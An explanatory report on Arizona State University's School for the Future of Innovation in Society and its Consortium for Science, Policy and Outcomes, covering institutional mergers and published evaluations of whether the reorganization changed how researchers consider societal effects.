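The Institute for the Future of Innovation in Society (IFIS), the school's companion institute for research centers, merged with ASU's Global Institute of Sustainability in 2020. The combined institute is now called the Global Institute of Sustainability and Innovation, and the words "and Innovation" come from IFIS's name. Schlosser and Dave White, the director of the combined institute, wrote in its *Leadership Directorate* that the merger brought in IFIS and "its nine core research programs", including CSPO. The 2022 magazine article on the laboratory confirms this.

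Guston stopped being interim co-director of IFIS and co-director of CSPO in June 2020, and the college opened in July. The merger probably took effect at about the same time, although neither account gives a month. Schlosser and White did not explain what became of IFIS's staff and budget.

CSPO's website contradicts this. In 2026 the footer of its staff page still described the consortium as a research unit of IFIS. The site was still active, since Farooque (2026), in *From The Archives*, was posting essays there as late as May, above the same footer. Most likely, nobody has updated the line. The laboratory has similar outdated wording elsewhere. Its 2023 directory described one center as "housed in" IFIS, and Global Futures Laboratory's *Our programs* still refers to the college's "four schools" just before listing five. The same page lists four institutes, none of which is IFIS.

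The statement by Schlosser and White is better evidence than a footer because they led the merged organization. It also explains ASU's 2023 description of CSPO. CSPO belongs to the Global Institute, which belongs to the laboratory.

The centers mostly survived. The Global Institute of Sustainability and Innovation's *Our signature programs and solutions* lists eleven under the heading "Future of Innovation in Society centers and programs". They include CSPO, the Risk Innovation Lab and the centers on energy, cities, futures and development that IFIS had launched by 2018. Some are additions, such as Leonardo, a think tank and publisher that connects art with science.

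The school and the consortium are now a small part of a much larger organization. CSPO was one of nine core programs in IFIS, all concerned with innovation and society, and is now one of more than 40 centers and units in the Global Institute. Global Futures Laboratory's *Global Institute of Sustainability and Innovation* lists the institute's four current research areas: climate action; ecology and conservation; food, energy and water systems; and sustainable cities. It lists exploring possible futures and improving how people make decisions separately, as "crosscutting capacities" that support work in those areas. Foresight at the institute is mainly a tool for environmental research, whereas CNS-ASU had used it to question new technologies.

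CSPO has remained more visible than the other centers from IFIS. It is one of nine centers that the laboratory describes individually in its list of programs, while most of the others from IFIS are only named under "additional programs".

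## What evidence is there that the reorganization achieved its aims?

ASU wanted the reorganization to create degrees, but its larger aim was a university whose structure would make researchers think about how their work affects society. The university's fundraising arm, ASU Foundation (2021), called SFIS the "vanguard" of an effort to make ASU more responsive and able to innovate faster. The best test would be a study of whether researchers outside the school now work differently because of it, but nobody seems to have published one. The existing evidence concerns ASU as a whole, the nanotechnology center that came before the school, or the school's income and reputation.

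### The case for success

In 2022, William Dabars and Kevin Dwyer published the fullest case that the reorganization achieved its aims. Both worked in the president's office and belonged to SFIS, Dabars as a research professor and Dwyer as a doctoral candidate. Dabars had also written two books with Crow about ASU's redesign, so this is a view from inside the administration.

Like Sarewitz in the 1990s, Dabars and Dwyer start from the point that more research does not automatically serve the public. They argue that a university therefore has to organize itself around the results it wants. In their account, ASU started doing this when Crow arrived in 2002 by regrouping researchers across disciplines and admitting every academically qualified applicant from Arizona.

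Dabars and Dwyer describe centers such as CNS-ASU as boundary organizations. Guston developed this term for organizations that work between scientists and people outside science, such as policy makers, and have to satisfy both. Dabars and Dwyer extend it to the whole university, quoting an earlier study by John Parker and Beatrice Crona, who wrote that ASU "aspires to be a boundary organization writ large".

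Their boldest claim is that ASU practiced responsible innovation "de facto", without using the name, while scholars were still working out the theory and in some ways before that. To support this, they match something at ASU to each of the four parts of a framework that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013.

| Part of the framework | What it asks of researchers | ASU's example |
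|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Think ahead about possible effects | Decision Center for a Desert City, which since 2004 has worked with local communities on water use |
| Reflexivity | Examine their own assumptions | STIR, which puts social researchers in laboratories |
| Inclusion | Give more people a voice in research | Wider access for students from underserved groups |
| Responsiveness | Change course as society's needs become clear | The charter's promise of responsibility to communities |

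The examples for anticipation and reflexivity fit well. The example for inclusion is about a different issue, because a university can admit many low-income students and still let its laboratories choose projects without consulting anyone outside. The example for responsiveness is a promise, and it doesn't show whether ASU kept it.

The claim about timing is only partly right. ASU's founding plan dates from 2004, nine years before the framework, but Guston's curriculum vitae lists work on a "center for responsible innovation" at Rutgers in 2003, before the move to ASU. Dabars and Dwyer also say that the scholarly frameworks emerged independently, although Guston and Erik Fisher, both at ASU, helped write one of them in 2013 with Owen, Stilgoe and Macnaghten. It is hard to say that ASU came first because the same small group was developing the theory and building the organizations at the same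 time.

### What outside researchers found

Dabars and Dwyer rely partly on Sally Randles, a researcher on responsible innovation who published a case study of ASU in 2017. She assessed ASU favorably, describing its entrepreneurial habits as "encultured, critical, reflexive, and collective". She had also helped develop a way to judge whether an idea has changed an organization's routines, incentives and shared language, or is mainly a facade for funders and other outsiders.

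Berghäuser and Daimer (2018), in *Global RRI Goals and Practices*, applied this method to ASU. They worked at an institute of Fraunhofer, a German research organization. The European Union paid for the study so that Fraunhofer and a Dutch counterpart could learn from ASU. In 2016 and 2017 they held 35 interviews with 39 people, from deans to graduate students.

One interview study found that ASU had reorganized many units into interdisciplinary schools and centers, and that most interviewees cared about the effects of research on society. But shared understanding often remained "at the surface", and people used words like "responsibility" and "impact" for very different activities. A physicist preferred the word "responsive" to "responsible". The director of one research center said that all that mattered was what could be "propagated through markets", while an SFIS professor wanted researchers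 to ask what a technology would do to a person's family ten years later. Another professor said that ASU was fast moving and growth-oriented, not a "slow moving reflective project driven by moral philosophers".

Interviewees tended to consider research responsible if it helped society, however the researchers had gone about it. Berghäuser and Daimer found only a few efforts on ethics, gender equality and open access to research, topics that European discussions of responsible innovation treat as central. None of these efforts had an explicit link to ASU's mission. Only a few key people at ASU, in CNS-ASU and SFIS, knew the European discussions. This suggests that two years after the school opened, its specialty had not spread far beyond it, though researchers who didn't know the European vocabulary weren't necessarily careless.

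According to the interviews, administrators found it hard to persuade established professors to work differently, so they hired people who already shared the university's goals. Berghäuser and Daimer, citing Randles, report that up to 1,800 faculty members left over the years, and they call the process partly "very painful". Without a normal departure rate for comparison, it is unclear how many left because of the changes. Those who stayed had the new goals in addition to the old ones, and reviewers at universities with conventional standards still evaluated their tenure cases.

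Berghäuser and Daimer found their interviewees through contacts at ASU and then through those people's contacts. They acknowledge that this favored people already active on questions of responsibility, and seven first-round interviewees were specialists from CNS-ASU or SFIS. This makes the praise less reliable but strengthens the finding of shallow agreement, since a random sample would probably have agreed even less.

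A study inside ASU's Biodesign Institute comes closer to testing the school's influence, because the institute had helped run CNS-ASU and its scientists had more contact than most with the people who founded SFIS. Guston and Tess Doezema, a graduate researcher, interviewed scientists there and held two focus groups, as part of a European project covering about a dozen countries. ASU News' *Political developments complicate efforts in responsible innovation* (2019) reported that how strongly the institute responded on matters such as ethics, gender equality and public engagement depended on the kind of policy behind each one. Federal reversals on gender and transparency did not appear to have affected the institute's work. The scientists' commitments were therefore fairly robust, but the pattern suggests that laws and funding agencies influenced the institute more than SFIS did.

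Results like these are not unusual. Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, studied responsible innovation at the EPSRC, Britain's main public funder of engineering and physical science. The idea became established at the funder before 2013 but made limited progress among university researchers, who had different ideas about what responsibility meant and how to do research. ASU changed its organization more than most universities have, and seems to have met the same resistance.

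Published criticism of the school itself is scarce. In November 2015 Crow circulated a letter asking for ideas about the school's direction. The philosopher and sociologist Steve Fuller replied in *A Response to Michael Crow* (2015), arguing that universities are too cautious about risk. He wanted a "proactionary" attitude, in which people try bold ideas in public and society compensates anyone harmed instead of forbidding the attempt. His suggestions included a curriculum on courage for all new undergraduates.

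Fuller's argument is a serious challenge to the school's aim. CNS-ASU tried to find problems with a technology before it spread, whereas Fuller would accept more of those problems for the sake of progress. But the compensation Fuller recommends works only for harms that people can repair with money and trace to a cause, so a society that followed this advice would still need people to work out in advance which harms those are.

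In the blog post *Pushing Past Neoliberalism*, Adam (2016), a former humanities academic, criticized Crow's letter more bluntly, complaining of "buzzwords and pitchman's logic" and doubting that Crow would do anything for people in insecure work. Both replies came within months of the school's opening, too early to judge its results.

### Evaluations of the nanotechnology center

Researchers have measured CNS-ASU's effects more carefully than the school's. In *Research Network Emergence*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019) asked whether the center had helped scattered scholars become a connected field. They collected 1,760 publications about nanotechnology and society, dating from 1990 to March 2013, and linked 292 of them to the center. Those 292 had co-authors in 29 US states and 22 countries. When they mapped who had written with whom, the center's members were in the middle of the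 network.

They also reported that the center's papers received 14 percent of the field's citations, almost a third more than its share of papers would predict. This doesn't match their own counts. The center's 292 papers are nearly 17 percent of the 1,760 papers, so 14 percent of citations would be less than its share. Either they made the comparison with a smaller set of papers or one of the figures is wrong. They also counted center members' citations of their own work, which would tend to raise the center's total.

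The evidence on co-authors is stronger. However, NSF had made CNS-ASU one of its two main centers on the subject, and funding on that scale would make almost any competent group central to a small field. Youtie and colleagues also mention a 2014 study by Shumpert and colleagues, which found that researchers on the ethics of nanotechnology mostly kept to their own topics.

In a companion study, *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science* (2019), Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues concluded that the center had helped natural scientists and engineers reflect on their work and respond to society's concerns. In spring 2013, the assessment team had surveyed all 798 people in the center's database, which included people who had attended only one event, and 440 replied. The team then interviewed 80 people who had been active in the center for more than a year.

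People who stay involved with a center for more than a year probably think well of it, and the survey did not include scientists who had never taken part. The evaluators also had ties to the center. Guston and Fisher co-wrote the study of scientists, Fisher co-wrote the publication study, and Jan Youtie was a co-investigator on the center's second NSF grant. These ties gave them access to records and people that outsiders might not have had, but no independent researcher has checked the main conclusion about scientists' attitudes.

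Neither study can show what SFIS added, because the survey and the publication data both date from 2013, two years before the school opened. CNS-ASU also had its own federal grant and was explicitly tasked with working with laboratories, while the school has to teach and find separate money for such work. An evaluation of the school would need to compare measures such as the number of ASU laboratories that worked with social researchers before and after 2015. If anything, the studies suggest that the center did not need a school to succeed, since it built its network while CSPO was still inside the College of Liberal Arts and Sciences.

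### The school's own measures

In 2017–18 the school spent $4,523,137 on research. Arizona State University's *ASU 2021 Year in Review* (2021) puts the university's total research spending at about $673 million in fiscal 2020, so the school's share was probably less than one percent. This does not reflect badly on the school, since many of its people study policy and ethics, which cost less than laboratory science. But its own projects were too small to change how ASU does research, so SFIS would have to do that by influencing other people's projects.

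The School for the Future of Innovation in Society also reported that the value of its research awards rose by 128 percent that year. The number of awards rose by only 9 percent, so the average award roughly doubled in size. NASA's large museum education award, which had moved to ASU in 2017, may account for much of the increase. If so, the increase came mostly from the transfer of an established project, not from the faculty becoming more successful in general.

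The school also cites CSPO's reputation. Its web page *Realizing new aspirations* says that CSPO is "consistently ranked" among the world's top ten science and technology think tanks, but does not name the ranking. The likely source is the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which a program at the University of Pennsylvania compiled from nominations and votes by academics, journalists, policy makers and think tank staff. Such a vote measures how well known and respected an organization is among the people who respond, not whether its advice improved any policy. CSPO was already in the index's top ten for 2015, when the school was only a few months old, so the ranking is little evidence of what the reorganization achieved.

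The same page credits the school with work that came before the school. In one example, CNS-ASU partnered with science museums to reach some ten million people with information and questions about nanotechnology. In another, a Phoenix city planner heard about CNS-ASU's ideas and ended up working with a graduate class on a study of the city's future. The page also lists employers of SFIS and CSPO graduates, including Intel, Google, NASA and the State Department, but not how many graduates went to each or what jobs they do.

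A more recent success came after the school was established. In October 2025, TIME magazine named SolarSPELL, Laura Hosman's digital library project, a "best invention", according to ASU News' *School for the Future of Innovation in Society*. The award came from outside ASU and recognized something that people use, though it is not an evaluation.

The school's first external review, the 2021–22 Academic Program Review, could have resolved many of these questions, but ASU does not appear to have published the findings. Guston, the school's founder, chaired the review just after stepping down as director, so he led the school's part in a review of his own work.

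### Recent public forums

CSPO's public forums are the clearest sign that the founders' methods are still in use. In 2025, more than 400 people in six Arizona communities discussed the future of nuclear energy, according to the ASU Foundation's *Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes*. That page is a fundraising appeal and does not include the participants' conclusions.

The next large project returned to the question CSPO began with in 1999. CSPO's *News Announcements* described plans for more than 225 people to meet on October 3, 2026, in Boston, Phoenix and Charleston, West Virginia, to discuss who should conduct, fund, set priorities for and oversee publicly funded science. That is an average of about 75 people at each site, as many as took part in the whole National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008. The plans allowed only one day for discussion, much less than in 2008, so more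 people would take part but in less depth.

No official body was waiting for the recommendations of the 2008 forum. CSPO partly solved this problem in 2014, when NASA paid $196,000 for a participatory assessment of the agency's plans to study asteroids, since an agency that pays for a public discussion has at least some reason to read the results. Being based in Washington may help CSPO find more such sponsors. It holds six to ten meetings a year there with federal officials, congressional staff and others, but attendance figures alone cannot show whether anyone in government changed a decision because of what members of the public said.

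The forums are also weak evidence that the reorganization achieved its aims, because CSPO was developing this kind of public discussion well before 2015. They show at most that two rounds of restructuring did not stop that work.

### Work on artificial intelligence

SFIS says it wants people to develop artificial intelligence and other technologies responsibly and govern them democratically, but AI has been a minor part of its work and CSPO's. The headlines from 2024 to 2026 in ASU News' *Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes* are mostly about research funding, biotechnology and carbon removal, and CSPO's announcements from the same period list no public forum on AI.

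The reorganization came closest to achieving its aims with the 2017–18 project on driverless vehicles. In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the school's own city. Many of the school's faculty commented in the national press, and four of them wrote an article urging developers to involve the public early. Thad Miller's undergraduate class also advised the city on safety standards, parking and the future of public transit. The project applied responsible innovation to a working AI system, though the cars had already been on the road for some time when the fatal accident drew wide attention to them.

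More recent work is on a small scale. Guston's curriculum vitae, from about 2024, lists Guston as a co-supervisor of three postdoctoral researchers in an AI and society program that ASU runs with the New York Academy of Sciences. The money came from the ASU president's strategic fund. Guston also led a $100,000 project on responsible innovation at Meta in 2022–23.

The school's best-known link to AI policy is Miles Brundage, who completed the HSD program in fall 2019 with Guston as chair of the dissertation committee. That year the two also published a chapter on the movements for responsible innovation. Brundage worked on policy from 2018 to 2024 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which directly connects the program to one of the companies where questions about the social effects of technology matter most. But this is only one career, and CSPO had created the doctoral program seven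 years before the school opened.
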